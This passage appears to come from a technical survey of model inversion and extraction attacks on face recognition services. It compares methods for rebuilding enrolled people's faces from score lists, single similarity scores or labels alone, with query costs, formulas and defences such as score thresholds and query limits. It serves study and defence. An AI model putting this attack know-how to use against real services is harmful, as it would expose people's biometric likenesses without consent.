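If the target scores 0.5 and the highest-scoring other class scores 0.3, the term is log 0.2. If the target scores lower than another class, a tiny positive constant replaces the difference. This search therefore needs two scores per query instead of one, but a top-k output with k of at least 2 supplies both whenever it includes the target, because the highest-scoring other class is always first or second on the list.

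Han and colleagues compared the two searches on classifiers that recognize up to 1,000 people, and Li and colleagues later ran both on publicly available models that recognize up to 10,575. The table gives transfer accuracy, as a range where the tests covered several models or generators.

| Tested by | People the model knows | MIRROR | Han and colleagues' search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 50 | 28% | 42% |
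| Han and colleagues | 200 | 33% | 48% |
| Han and colleagues | 1,000 | 41–57% | 66–80% |
| Li and colleagues | 2,622 | 57–61% | 61–71% |
| Li and colleagues | 8,631 | 24–55% | 41–71% |
| Li and colleagues | 10,575 | 16–47% | 0–53% |

The attackers had the full score vector in all these tests, so missing scores cannot explain the differences between rows. The photographs, models and judges also varied, so the two columns are easier to compare than the rows. Li and colleagues warn that some of the newer search's successes are badly distorted pictures that also fooled the judging model.

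Even so, the rows for 50 and 200 people suggest that having few classes does not make every part of the task easier. Han and colleagues found that accuracy on these classifiers began to fall if the search ran too long, which they attribute to overfitting. A plausible reason is that a classifier of few people needs few features to tell them apart, so a face can score highly without looking much like the target. This may apply to the model that An and colleagues trained on Clarifai's platform, but less clearly to Azure, which returns a similarity to each enrolled person.

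*Distributional Black-Box Model Inversion Attack with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Bao, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses two agents to search for a region of good latent vectors rather than a single vector. One agent sets the centre of the region and the other its width. The reward depends only on the target's score. On three classifiers of 1,000 people, Bao and colleagues report success rates of 86% to 92%, compared with 64% to 81% for Han and colleagues' search and 45% to 64% for MIRROR. On a FaceScrub classifier, however, their attack reached 37.5%, below Han and colleagues' 42%. *PPO-MI* (2025) presents another reinforcement learning search, designed to use fewer queries.

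### When the target is not on the list

The commercial test provides little evidence about shortened lists because it involved only eight people. Both services' default limits are ten results or more, so their lists probably included all eight. Only a minimum score could have excluded the target. An and colleagues do not say what their search does when the target is missing from the results.

In a larger gallery, the target may at first be missing from every list of scores the API returns. Treating the missing scores as zero gives every candidate face the same fitness, so the genetic algorithm has no basis for selecting among them. The attacker also can't start from a photograph of the target, as someone trying to fool a classifier could, because the purpose of the attack is to obtain one.

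A simple model shows how the problem grows. Suppose each generated face is equally likely to bring up any of the n people, and the service returns k of them. Then:

chance that the target is still missing after m faces = (1 − k/n)ᵐ

The average wait for the target's first appearance is n/k faces.

| People enrolled (n) | Average wait, k = 1 | Average wait, k = 10 | Faces needed for a 95% chance, k = 10 |
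|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 530 | 530 | 53 | about 160 |
| 8,631 | 8,631 | about 860 | about 2,600 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | about 300,000 |

With k fixed, the average number of queries before a given person appears in the results grows in proportion to the size of the gallery. For a gallery of a million people and ten results per answer, that would be about 100,000 queries, or $100 at $0.001 a query. An attacker could afford this, but the provider might well notice that much traffic.

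Real galleries are much less even than this model assumes. Li and colleagues sent generated faces to a classifier of 8,631 people and counted how often each person got the top score. The model predicts that after 20,000 faces, 10% of the people would never have got it. The actual share was 66% with a generator trained on CelebA, and 54% with one trained on FFHQ, a more varied collection of faces. With the CelebA generator, doubling the number of faces from 10,000 to 20,000 reduced the share only from 75% to 66%, because most of the additional faces went to people who had already got the top score many times.

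These figures are for k = 1. The result for k = 10 can be roughly estimated, because 2,000 lists of ten names contain as many names as 20,000 single answers. If the lower places were as unevenly distributed as first place, more than half of the people would still be missing from the lists after 2,000 faces, about as many queries as the Azure test used. The true share is probably smaller, since a person who never ranks first may still rank fifth or eighth for many of the generated faces. Li and colleagues do not report how many people reached the top ten.

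The protection is also uneven, because some people come up often whichever generator the attacker uses. Using 40,000 faces, Li and colleagues listed the 300 people who ranked first most often with each of the two generators. They found 63 people on both lists, compared with about ten expected by chance. An attacker who targets one particular person may wait a very long time, but one who would accept any enrolled person can start with those who appear early.

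The attacker waits for the target to appear on the list mostly at the start. One batch of generated faces works for every target, because the attacker can search the recorded answers for each name. Once a face has brought the target onto the list, the genetic algorithm cannot lose the target again, because it always keeps its best face. It counts any child face that leaves the target off the list as a failure.

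The wait could be longer than the table suggests if the minimum score is high and callers cannot lower it. In the simple model, requesting 100 candidates from Azure, the most it allows, makes the average wait a tenth as long as requesting ten. Clarifai lets callers request particular classes by name, which removes the wait when the target can be requested this way.

Li and colleagues' own attack, SMILE, shows how useful the full score vector is at this stage. The attacker sends 2,500 generated faces to the service and uses the returned scores to train a rough local copy of the model. The attacker then searches the copy, which requires no queries, and refines the resulting face with about 1,000 queries to the real model. A first target therefore takes 3,500 queries, compared with Li and colleagues' count of 120,000 for MIRROR. After 2,500 faces, between 84% and 88% of the classifier's 8,631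 people had never received the highest score. Yet SMILE's transfer accuracy on that classifier was between 39% and 74% for 49 targets, depending on the generator and the type of copy.

The copy can use small scores to learn about people who never rank first, but an API that returned only the top ten scores would withhold 8,621 of the 8,631 in each answer. The refinement stage would still work with the target's score alone, but the attacker would have much less help finding a good starting face.

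## Rebuilding a face from a single similarity score

A face verification service returns only one similarity score, but that score is always for the target, so the attacker doesn't have to wait for the target's name to appear in a list of returned matches.

The score comes from comparing two vectors, and an attacker can use their geometry to combine many single scores.

### Faces as directions

A modern face recognition model turns a photograph into an embedding, a list of typically 128 to 1,024 numbers. Training brings the embeddings of one person's photographs close together and moves different people's embeddings apart. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) describes how a login system stores an embedding when a user enrols, computes a new one at each login, and accepts the user if the two are close.

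Many current models scale every embedding to length one, so that only its direction matters. Cosine similarity then measures how close two embeddings a and b are:

similarity = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + a_d b_d

Here d is the number of dimensions, which is how many numbers each embedding contains. The result is the cosine of the angle between the two directions. It is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In two dimensions, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) have a similarity of 0.6, which corresponds to an angle of about 53 degrees.

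Face embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so those of two strangers are usually almost at right angles, and even a modest similarity suggests the same person. In *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation*, Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) cite 70 degrees as a typical limit for a match, a cosine similarity of about 0.34.

An attacker who recovers an embedding is close to having the face. Prabhakar and colleagues cite success rates of over 90% for networks that turn unprotected embeddings into faces the recognition model accepts.

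### A search guided by one number

End users rarely see embeddings, so Razzhigaev, Kireev and colleagues set out to rebuild faces from similarity scores alone in *Darker than Black-Box* (2021). *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer method, DarkerBB.

DarkerBB builds its candidate faces from eigenfaces, the patterns of pixel differences that account for most of the variation in a collection of faces. The researchers extracted 1,024 of them from FFHQ with a standard statistical method, principal component analysis. Each candidate is the average FFHQ face plus a weighted sum of these patterns:

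face = average face + c₁ × eigenface 1 + … + c₁₀₂₄ × eigenface 1,024

The attacker adjusts only the 1,024 weights. This avoids most images that look nothing like a face, as a search in a generator's latent space does, but it needs no generator.

The search starts from the average face. At each step, the attacker draws a small random change u to all the weights, submits one face with u added and one with u subtracted, and compares the two similarities, s₊ and s₋:

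new weights = old weights + step size × (s₊ − s₋) × u

Suppose there are two weights, both zero, and u is (0.3, −0.1). The service returns 0.14 for the face with u added and 0.10 for the other. With a step size of 5, the new weights are 5 × 0.04 × (0.3, −0.1) = (0.06, −0.02). If the two scores were swapped, the weights would move in the opposite direction.

A single random change gives only a rough estimate of which direction to move, but the errors tend to cancel out over thousands of steps. Each step takes two queries, however many weights there are. Fredrikson and colleagues' pixel-by-pixel method needed about 20,600 queries per step.

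Razzhigaev and colleagues ran ten short searches for each face and continued the most promising one, for a total of about 20,000 steps. This works out to 40,000 queries, although the paper's description of its computing resources gives 20,000. At $0.001 per query, 40,000 queries would cost $40.

### How DarkerBB compares with attacks on whole embeddings

The researchers tested DarkerBB on two published models, ArcFace and FaceNet, rather than on a commercial service. They used three standard sets of photo pairs. LFW contains everyday photos, AgeDB-30 pairs photos taken at different ages, and CFP-FP pairs frontal views with profiles.

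The evaluation replaced the first photograph in each same-person pair with its reconstruction. A recognition model then classified each pair as matching or not. The success measure was the share of all pairs classified correctly, including the unaltered pairs of different people. Half the pairs in each set showed the same person, so guessing would score 50%.

When the attacked model also judged the reconstructions, accuracy was within one percentage point of the result for real photographs on all three sets. This mainly confirms that the search raised its target score. The table shows the harder test, in which a different model judged the reconstructions. For comparison, it includes ID3PM, a method by Kansy and colleagues that receives the whole embedding and uses a much stronger image generator.

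| Attacked model and judge | Method | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CFP-FP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet, judged by ArcFace | DarkerBB | 95.8% | 83.5% | 89.8% |
| FaceNet, judged by ArcFace | ID3PM | 97.7% | 88.2% | 94.5% |
| ArcFace, judged by FaceNet | DarkerBB | 92.2% | 82.0% | 83.2% |
| InsightFace, judged by FaceNet | ID3PM | 96.0% | 79.2% | 87.4% |
| None (real photographs), judged by ArcFace | – | 99.8% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
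| None (real photographs), judged by FaceNet | – | 99.2% | 91.6% | 95.7% |

DarkerBB scored two to five points below ID3PM in five of the six comparisons and three points above it in the other. By this measure, an attacker with enough queries does almost as well seeing one similarity score at a time as seeing the embedding.

The measure is generous, though. At 83.2% accuracy, the judge got 16.8% of all pairs wrong, and if all the errors were rejected reconstructions, a third of the reconstructions failed. The researchers also chose the judge's threshold separately for each test, apparently using pairs that included reconstructions. A service with a fixed threshold might reject more reconstructions.

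Longer searches did not produce better faces. In attacks on ArcFace, the similarity measured by ArcFace was still rising after 45,000 steps, but the similarity measured by FaceNet levelled off after 20,000 to 25,000 steps and sometimes fell. The later steps probably exploited peculiarities of ArcFace rather than improving the likeness. The number of eigenfaces mattered less. Accuracy on LFW, measured by FaceNet, was 89.5% with 256 eigenfaces and 92.2% with 1,024.

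### How many single scores reveal an embedding

DarkerBB needs so many queries because it uses each pair of scores only to choose the next step. An attacker can learn more from each score by comparing the target with reference faces whose embeddings are known.

Suppose embeddings had only two dimensions and the target's was (x₁, x₂). A reference face at (1, 0) has a similarity of 0.6 with the target, so x₁ is 0.6. Because the embedding has length one, x₂ must be 0.8 or −0.8. A second reference face, at (0.8, 0.6), has a similarity of 0.96:

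0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × x₂ = 0.96

This gives x₂ = 0.8, so two scores determine the whole embedding. Each score provides one such equation, so in d dimensions, d reference faces are enough if none of their embeddings is a linear combination of the others. For a model with 512-dimensional embeddings, 512 exact scores from such faces would reveal as much as a leaked embedding.

An attacker can also approximate the target with fewer reference faces than the embedding has dimensions. Suppose the target is at (0.6, 0.64, 0.48) in three dimensions, and two reference faces reveal only the first two coordinates. The attacker can set the third to zero and rescale the result to length one, which gives about (0.68, 0.73, 0). Its similarity with the target is 0.88.

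Kim and colleagues proved a general version of this. With q reference faces in d dimensions, the squared similarity between the partial reconstruction and a random target averages q/d. For 128 reference faces and 512 dimensions, the similarity is about √(128/512) = 0.5, well above the 0.34 needed for a match. As with a hidden tail, the attacker can calculate the total size of the missing part but not how it is divided, though a match does not require knowing the division.

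In practice, the attacker does not know the service's embeddings of the reference faces either. *Scores Tell Everything about Bob* (Kim, Tan and colleagues, 2024) instead uses embeddings from a local recognition model. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (Paik, Kim and colleagues, 2026) explains that this works because well-trained models largely agree on how similar two faces are. The attacker can therefore combine the service's scores with the local embeddings, solve the equations, and use a local inversion network to turn the solution into a face.

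Paik and colleagues go further and recover the geometry of the service's own embeddings. The attacker submits pairs of reference faces and records the similarity of each pair. Anyone who knows the angles between several arrows can draw them on a sheet of paper, even without knowing which way up the sheet should be. The same is true in hundreds of dimensions. If the columns of a matrix A are the unknown embeddings, the table of similarities is

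S = AᵀA

From S, the matrix of similarities between the reference faces, the attacker can calculate a matrix L such that LᵀL = S. The columns of L are the service's embeddings of those faces, all rotated or mirrored in the same way. This does not change any similarity, so the attacker can use L to place further faces in the same space by comparing them with the reference faces.

### From displayed confidence to similarity

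The equations require cosine similarities, but Amazon and Tencent display a confidence score and do not publish the formula behind it. In their 2025 study, Kim and colleagues assumed that it follows a logistic curve:

displayed confidence = h / (1 + exp(−a(s − m))) + b

Here s is the cosine similarity, m sets the curve's midpoint, a its steepness, h its height and b its offset. The researchers submitted pairs of reference faces to the service and calculated the similarity of each pair with their own model. They then fitted the constants to the two sets of numbers. With the fitted curve, they could work backwards from any displayed score to estimate the similarity behind it.

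An invented example shows where this becomes unreliable. With h = 1, a = 20, m = 0.3 and b = 0, a confidence of 0.88 corresponds to a similarity of 0.40, 0.99 to 0.53, and 0.999 to 0.65. The last two similarities differ by 0.12, but their confidences differ by only 0.009. The curve is equally flat at the top and bottom, so a small rounding error in the confidence there becomes a large error in the similarity.

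Most comparisons between strangers score near the bottom of the scale. Paik and colleagues used Amazon's service, which displays scores from 0 to 100, to compare all pairs of faces from 8,192 people. Only one pair in 1,000 scored above about 23, and one in 100,000 above about 69. Scores far below Amazon's default match threshold of 80 can therefore still contain information about a face.

### What 100 scores achieved on Amazon and Tencent

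Kim and colleagues tried to generate a face that a service would accept as the target but that visibly belonged to a different group, such as a man's face that matched a woman. They took 100 reference faces with the desired attribute and used the scores to calculate how to combine their embeddings. They also measured the similarities among the reference faces to correct for overlap. They counted an attempt as successful only if the service accepted the match and the new face showed the desired attribute.

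The table compares this with an attack that used only the researchers' own model. The Amazon results are for male reference faces and the default threshold. The Tencent results are for white reference faces and the lower of two thresholds.

| Service and target photographs | Own model only | With 100 scores |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, LFW | 48.0% | 91.5% |
| Amazon, FairFace | 0.01% | 93.9% |
| Tencent, LFW | 91.6% | 81.8% |
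| Tencent, FairFace | 0% | 72.9% |

The FairFace results show most clearly how much information the scores contain. More than three quarters of the people in FairFace are not white, while public training sets consist mostly of white faces, so the researchers' own model poorly predicted how the services would score these targets. On Amazon, the 100 scores made up for almost all of this weakness, and the success rate without the correction for overlap was 69.3%.

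However, the scores gave only an approximate position. At a threshold of 99, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement, the success rate on FairFace fell from 93.9% to 13.7%. On Tencent, using the scores made the attack on LFW less successful with white reference faces but more successful with Black and Asian ones. Kim and colleagues do not explain the decline.

These results also weaken the case that DarkerBB's faces are good likenesses. If a service can match a man's face to a woman's, matching embeddings do not show that two faces look alike to a person. Razzhigaev and colleagues did not ask human viewers to identify the faces, and they acknowledge that faces optimised for a machine's score may look less convincing to people.

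Paik and colleagues also tested the value of the scores by using about $100 worth of Amazon queries to design faces that would each match as many strangers as possible. In 17 of 18 comparisons, these faces matched more people than faces designed with a local model alone. They matched 1.75 to 6.6 times as many people as ordinary faces did, compared with 2.9 to 9.5 times as many on one of the open models. Paik and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on Amazon to errors in converting confidence to similarity. But to save money they also used half as many reference faces there and skipped a final refinement, so the conversion may explain only part of the difference.

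### Who can obtain the scores

To rebuild an unknown face, an attacker needs scores against that person's enrolled photograph. In the commercial tests, the researchers supplied both pictures in each comparison, so none of the faces was unknown to them.

Paik and colleagues think only an insider, such as a developer of the service, would normally see scores against an enrolled person. Login systems usually show users only whether they have been accepted, and often allow no more than a few dozen attempts. Razzhigaev and colleagues consider more open services, such as a look-alike finder that shows how similar an uploaded face is to a particular user's.

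Where scores are available, a query limit hinders DarkerBB much more than an attack with fixed reference faces. By the q/d rule, reaching a similarity of 0.34 in 512 dimensions takes about 60 scores. Thirty would give about 0.24, which is near the match thresholds of 0.18 to 0.24 for the open models Kim and colleagues tested. The reference faces also do not depend on earlier answers, so a provider cannot detect the attack by looking for faces that gradually improve.

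DarkerBB compares pairs of very similar faces, so even slight rounding can make their scores equal and leave no difference to guide the search. Equations from fixed reference faces are less sensitive to rounding. In 512 dimensions, the similarity between the target and a random direction is typically about 0.04 above or below zero. Rounding similarities to the nearest 0.01 would preserve most of this information, but rounding to the nearest 0.1 would round about three quarters of them to zero.

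A minimum score that callers cannot lower could block both approaches. If Amazon withheld every score below 80, an attacker would learn from nearly all comparisons with strangers only that the faces did not match. DarkerBB's average face would then probably give the search no score to improve.

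## Rebuilding faces when no scores are returned

A recognition service that returns no scores must still return a name, so attacks that use only names show the most protection a service can gain by shortening its list of scores.

Removing the scores does prevent input reconstruction, the recovery of the particular photograph a customer submitted. Two photographs of the same person, one smiling and one in profile, produce the same label, so the label doesn't reveal which one was submitted. The attacker has to switch to class reconstruction, a change of goal that *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025) also describes.

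Class reconstruction also becomes harder, because the label stays the same while a face gradually improves. But the attacker can still send slightly altered versions of a face. The more of these that keep the target's name, the more confident the model probably is about that face. *Robust Privacy* (2026) identifies this sensitivity to small changes as a key enabler of inversion, with or without scores.

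### Estimating the scores from mistakes

Ye and Zhu estimate the missing score from how often the service makes mistakes on noisy photographs. Their attack has five steps:

1. The attacker collects photographs of the target person, adds random noise of strength σ to each, and sends them to the service. The share that the service mislabels is the error rate μ.
2. The attacker converts μ into a distance d from the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one name to another.
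3. The attacker trains a simple local model, a logistic regression, to separate the target's photographs from other people's. In such a model, the size of the weights, ‖w‖, fixes how distance translates into a score.
4. The attacker uses ‖w‖ to turn d into a score for the target and divides the remainder equally among all the other people.
5. The attacker repeats this with different subsets of the photographs and trains an inversion network on the estimated score lists.

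The two conversions are:

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

estimated score = 1 / (1 + exp(−d × ‖w‖))

Φ⁻¹(μ) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share μ of the area to its left. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the service mislabels 10% of the noisy photographs. Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the distance d is 0.64. If ‖w‖ is 2.4, the estimated score is 0.82, and in a ten-person classifier each of the other nine people gets 0.02. If the service mislabelled 30%, the estimate would fall to 0.65. The distance formula is exact only for a flat boundary, so it is approximate for a neural network.

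The equal split is almost certainly wrong, but the error does little harm. Small scores mostly help tell apart photographs of the same person, which a label cannot do anyway. The inversion network only has to learn what the person's photographs have in common, and Ye and Zhu argue that slight changes in its input hardly affect that. They also tried giving larger shares to people whose pictures were closer to the target's, but this did not noticeably improve the results.

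Ye and Zhu tested the attack on a classifier of 526 people from FaceScrub. The attacker had about 20 photographs of each person, deliberately poor ones such as profiles. Sending one noisy copy of each photograph would take about 9,200 queries. They measured the squared pixel error of the rebuilt faces, not whether a second model recognized them. The error was 0.221 with labels alone, 0.219 with the top score, and 0.179 with the full score vector. Setting the named person's score to 1 instead of estimating it gave 0.297. The estimate therefore replaced the top score almost completely, but it did not make up for the absence of the other 525 scores.

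Those other scores reduced the error more when the model recognized more people. In a separate comparison with ten people, the error was 0.218 from labels and 0.209 from full vectors. With 526 people, it was 0.209 from labels and 0.171 from full vectors.

The attack's main weakness is that the attacker must already have photographs of the target. When Ye and Zhu used CelebA photographs of strangers instead, the label-only attack produced "average" faces that looked alike whoever the target was, while the full-vector attack still worked reasonably well. The classifier has no correct name for a stranger, so its error rate on their photographs is meaningless. An attacker with 20 photographs of the target already knows roughly what they look like, and gains at most a frontal view if the photographs are all profiles. The original paper's abstract describes reconstructing the input records, but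 the abstract of the journal version, *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks*, describes the output only as representative samples.

### Moving away from the boundary

Kahla, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Boundary Repulsion*, rebuilt faces without using any photographs of the target. They assumed that a face deep inside the region the model assigns to a person is more typical of that person than one near the edge. Their attack searches the latent vectors of an image generator trained on public photographs for one that produces such a face.

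The attacker first sends generated faces to the service until one gets the target's name. The attacker then picks 32 random directions from that face's latent vector, takes a point at distance R in each, and asks the service to label the 32 resulting faces. Some of them get other names, and the search moves away from those:

new vector = old vector − step size × (sum of the directions that lost the target's name) / 32

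If the new face no longer gets the target's name, the attacker undoes the move and draws new points. If all 32 points get the target's name, the attacker multiplies R by 1.3 and continues. The search stops after 1,000 failed attempts at one radius and returns the centre of the largest sphere that fitted inside the target's region.

A two-dimensional example shows how this finds the middle of a region. Suppose the service gives the target's name to every point in a square where both coordinates run from 0 to 8. The search starts near a corner, at (1, 1), with a radius of 2. To keep the example short, it tests only four points, right, left, above and below, and uses a step size of 6.

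- The points (3, 1) and (1, 3) get the target's name, but (−1, 1) and (1, −1) do not. The directions that failed are (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Their sum divided by four is (−0.25, −0.25), so the search moves by (1.5, 1.5) to (2.5, 2.5).
- All four points at radius 2 now lie inside the square, so the radius grows to 2.6. The left and bottom points then fall just outside, at −0.1, and the search moves by another (1.5, 1.5) to (4, 4).
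- All four points fit at radii 2.6 and 3.38. At 4.39 they all fall outside, and their directions cancel out. The search stops at (4, 4), the centre of the square.

A single label shows only whether the model identifies a face as the target, but labels for 32 points around that face show how secure the identification is and which way to move. Kahla and colleagues proved that for a linear classifier, as the sampling radius grows, the average direction approaches the direction that increases the target's lead over the runner-up fastest. A neural network's decision boundaries are curved, so a larger radius helps only up to a point.

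The experiments followed this pattern. The attacked model was a classifier of 1,000 people from CelebA, and a second classifier checked the rebuilt faces. It recognised the target in 23% of faces whose sphere had reached the starting radius of 2, 72% at a radius of 7.43, which every search reached, and 80% at 12.55, which 71% of searches reached. The rate fell at larger radii. An attacker cannot tell which radius is best, but few searches went far past it.

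Kahla and colleagues reached 75.7% for 300 targets, using a generator trained on photographs of 9,177 other people. An attack with access to the classifier's parameters reached 82%, but an older attack with the same access reached only 32%. They think the older attack gets stuck on faces that score highly while similar faces do not. The sphere test rules out such faces. On a 200-person FaceScrub classifier, boundary repulsion reached 35.7%, compared with 48% for the better of the two parameter-based attacks. On 50 people from another collection, PubFig83, boundary repulsion reached 66%, compared with 62% for that same attack.

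In their only comparison with an attack that uses scores, they gave Yang and colleagues' inversion network a one-hot vector instead of real scores. The network reached 1.7% on the CelebA classifier, but this result provides little evidence of how much real scores help an attacker.

### Training substitutes on labels

LOKT (label-only inversion via knowledge transfer) copies the service's model only to reconstruct faces from it. In *Label-Only Model Inversion Attacks via Knowledge Transfer*, Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2023) train substitutes, which are local models that imitate the service's labels. The attacker can read every score and parameter of the substitutes, and so can search for a face without querying the service again.

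The simplest way to train a substitute is to have the service label public photographs. Against a classifier of 1,000 people from CelebA, this succeeded only 5.9% of the time. The substitute gets few training examples of people the service rarely names. Adding altered copies of photographs to balance the number of examples per person raised the success rate to 9.6%.

LOKT generates the missing examples instead. A generator takes random numbers and a name, and produces a face meant to match that name. The service labels the face, and a local classifier learns to predict that label, even if it differs from the requested name. The classifier's predictions then help train the generator, so the requested and returned names match more often as training continues, and rare names get more examples. Another part of the system compares the generated faces with public photographs to keep them realistic.

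This raised the success rate to 42.1% with the same inversion method as before. Nguyen and colleagues then had the service label 500,000 more generated faces, trained three larger substitutes on them, and switched to a stronger inversion method. The rate rose to 93.9%.

A model trained only on labels can still supply useful scores. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to neural networks learning common patterns before exceptions. The substitute soon gives high scores to faces that clearly show a person's features, and the original model tends to score those faces highly too. The substitute rarely gives a high score to a strange-looking face that happens to get the same label, because that face does not fit the pattern. In their tests, few of the faces that scored highly on the substitute scored poorly on the original.

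They also ran boundary repulsion on the same classifiers. The table shows how often a second classifier recognised the target.

| People the model knows | Source of public faces | Boundary repulsion | LOKT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (CelebA) | other people in CelebA | 73.9% | 93.9% |
| 1,000 (CelebA) | FFHQ | 43.0% | 62.1% |
| 200 (FaceScrub) | other people in FaceScrub | 40.2% | 58.6% |
| 200 (FaceScrub) | FFHQ | 37.3% | 53.7% |
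| 50 (PubFig83) | other people in PubFig83 | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| 50 (PubFig83) | FFHQ | 72.8% | 94.4% |

Training the generator on public faces from a different collection greatly reduced both attacks' success on CelebA but improved it on PubFig83. The rest of PubFig83 contains only 33 people, too few to train a good generator. So both attacks partly make up for missing scores with what the generator learned from public photographs.

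### Labels and scores in the same test

In *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks*, Liu and Zhu (2026) measure more directly how much the scores help an attacker. They ran boundary repulsion and Han and colleagues' score-based search on the same face, iris and palm-print classifiers. They counted an attack as successful only if both the attacked classifier and an independent one recognised the right person.

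| Images | People the model knows | Labels only | Full scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 530 | 52.1% | 57.9% |
| Irises | 150 | 66.0% | 90.7% |
| Palm prints | 50 | 20.0% | 54.0% |

For faces, removing every score lowered the attacker's success rate by only six percentage points, but the label-only search used many more queries. It was allowed 100,000 per person, not counting those needed to find a starting face. The score-based search ran for at most 10,000 rounds. Li and colleagues' count for this search implies two queries per round, or at most 20,000 in total.

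The difference was much larger for palm prints, where the label-only search succeeded for 10 of the 50 people and the score-based search for 27. The attackers had only 4,682 public palm images, compared with 195,721 public faces. This shortage affected both searches, so it does not by itself explain the wider gap.

LOKT did badly in these tests. On compressed versions of the iris classifier, it succeeded for 3% to 5% of people, compared with 51% to 63% for boundary repulsion. Liu and Zhu used one substitute instead of three and had 17,000 public iris images. LOKT's lead on CelebA may therefore depend on having many public images, or on how the attacker trains the substitutes.

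*Unstoppable Attack* (2023) replaces the search with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into an image step by step. The attacker trains it on public images and the labels the service gives them, then enters a name and gets a picture. Training needs only one query per public image. Liu and Zhu tried this attack on palm prints because the other label-only attacks had recovered so few of them, but it also had little success.

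### What the attacker pays instead

Published query counts for boundary repulsion differ widely. Kahla and colleagues report 10,000 to 16,000 queries per person. Nguyen and colleagues counted 17.98 million for the whole attack on the CelebA classifier, or about 60,000 per person if they attacked the same 300 people. The lower count probably excludes the end of the search, since 1,000 failed attempts with 32 points each take 32,000 queries alone.

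LOKT needed 12.66 million queries on the same classifier, 30% fewer in total than boundary repulsion, but the attacker has to pay for nearly all of them before rebuilding the first face. At $0.001 per query, reconstructing one person would cost about $60 with boundary repulsion and $12,660 with LOKT. LOKT can reuse one set of substitutes for everyone the classifier recognizes, so it becomes cheaper when the attacker reconstructs more than about 210 people.

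A query limit would therefore hinder LOKT most. Its 12.66 million queries would take about five days at 1,800 requests a minute, Google Cloud's default for object labels, and almost seven years at the 5,000 calls a day that Jeong and colleagues cite for Clarifai. Boundary repulsion against one person would take 12 days at the Clarifai limit. Researchers have begun to work on reducing the number of queries. *DiffMI* (2025), a paper on inverting face recognition models, cites a label-only attack called "Adaptive boundary exclusion for limited queries".

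These figures also assume that the service returns the target's name at least once. Boundary repulsion cannot start without a face that the service labels as the target, and Li and colleagues point out that LOKT also needs at least one such face. If the model can recognize thousands of people, the service may never return many of their names.

Li and colleagues therefore aimed to rebuild the faces of as many people as possible with few queries, whoever they were. They chose the people whose names came up most often, trained a substitute model on the labels, and attacked the substitute without querying the service again. The success rate was 16% to 39% with 2,500 labelled faces and 24% to 55% with 20,000, depending on the classifier, the generator and the type of substitute. At $0.001 per query, labelling 2,500 faces would cost $2.50.

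### What the judging classifier misses

Except for Ye and Zhu's pixel errors, the results in this section are success rates measured by a second classifier trained to recognize the same people as the first. *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation* (Ho, Koh and colleagues, 2025) tested such classifiers on rebuilt faces that did not show the right person. The classifiers accepted between 74% and 98% of these faces as the target. When Ho and colleagues assigned random names to ordinary photographs of strangers, the classifiers accepted fewer than 1% as matches.

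A pattern that misleads one classifier often misleads another trained for the same task on the same photographs. Liu and Zhu require both classifiers to agree, but this doesn't exclude faces with patterns that mislead both.

The 98% figure came from a CelebA classifier and the same inversion method that LOKT runs on its substitutes. The study shares two authors with LOKT. The 98% covers only faces already known to be failures, so it does not show that most of LOKT's successes are false. If there were few such failures, the 93.9% success rate would be nearly right, but a judge that accepts almost all of them cannot be used to count them.

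Independent classifiers used as judges do catch some failures. When boundary repulsion was run on compressed versions of the palm-print classifier, the attacked model assigned the final image to the right person in at least 90% of cases, but the independent classifier did so for only 12% to 24% of people. Ho and colleagues propose replacing the independent classifier with a general-purpose AI model that can compare images, since it has not been trained to tell these particular people apart. When they reassessed 27 combinations of attack, classifier and data with such a model, they found consistently high rates of false successes.

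Nguyen and colleagues also showed participants five real photographs of a person and two rebuilt faces, one from LOKT and one from boundary repulsion. Participants preferred LOKT's face 64.3% of the time. This result ranks the two attacks, but participants had to choose a face even if neither looked much like the person.

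## Copying a classifier from shortened score lists

LOKT trains copies of a service's model only to rebuild faces from them. In model extraction, the copy itself is the goal. If the model is simple, the attacker can use the returned scores to set up equations and solve for its parameters. Otherwise, the attacker trains a new model to imitate the service's answers. Shortening the score list makes solving the equations much harder, but a trained copy may lose only a few percent of its accuracy if a handful of scores remain.

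### Solving for the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) demonstrated the equation method in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*. The easiest case is logistic regression with two classes. The model multiplies each of its d input numbers by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and turns the total into a score p with the logistic function. A logarithm reverses that last step:

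log(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The attacker chose each x and received p from the API, so only the weights and b are unknown. Suppose x is a single number. When x is 0, p is 0.5, and log(0.5/0.5) is 0, so b is 0. When x is 1, p is 0.88, and log(0.88/0.12) is about 2, so the weight is about 2. With d weights, d + 1 answers are enough if the inputs are linearly independent.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most to copy their two-class models. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested. The number of queries depends on the number of input features, so a model trained on a million records takes as many queries to copy as one trained on a thousand records with the same number of features.

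Softmax scores share a denominator that contains every class's parameters, but it cancels when the attacker divides one score by another:

log(score of class i / score of class j) = (wᵢ − wⱼ) · x + (bᵢ − bⱼ)

Here wᵢ · x is the weighted sum of the inputs for class i. In the earlier five-person example, the top two scores were 0.6 and 0.2. The logarithm of their ratio is 1.1, which is the difference between the raw numbers 2.5 and 1.4.

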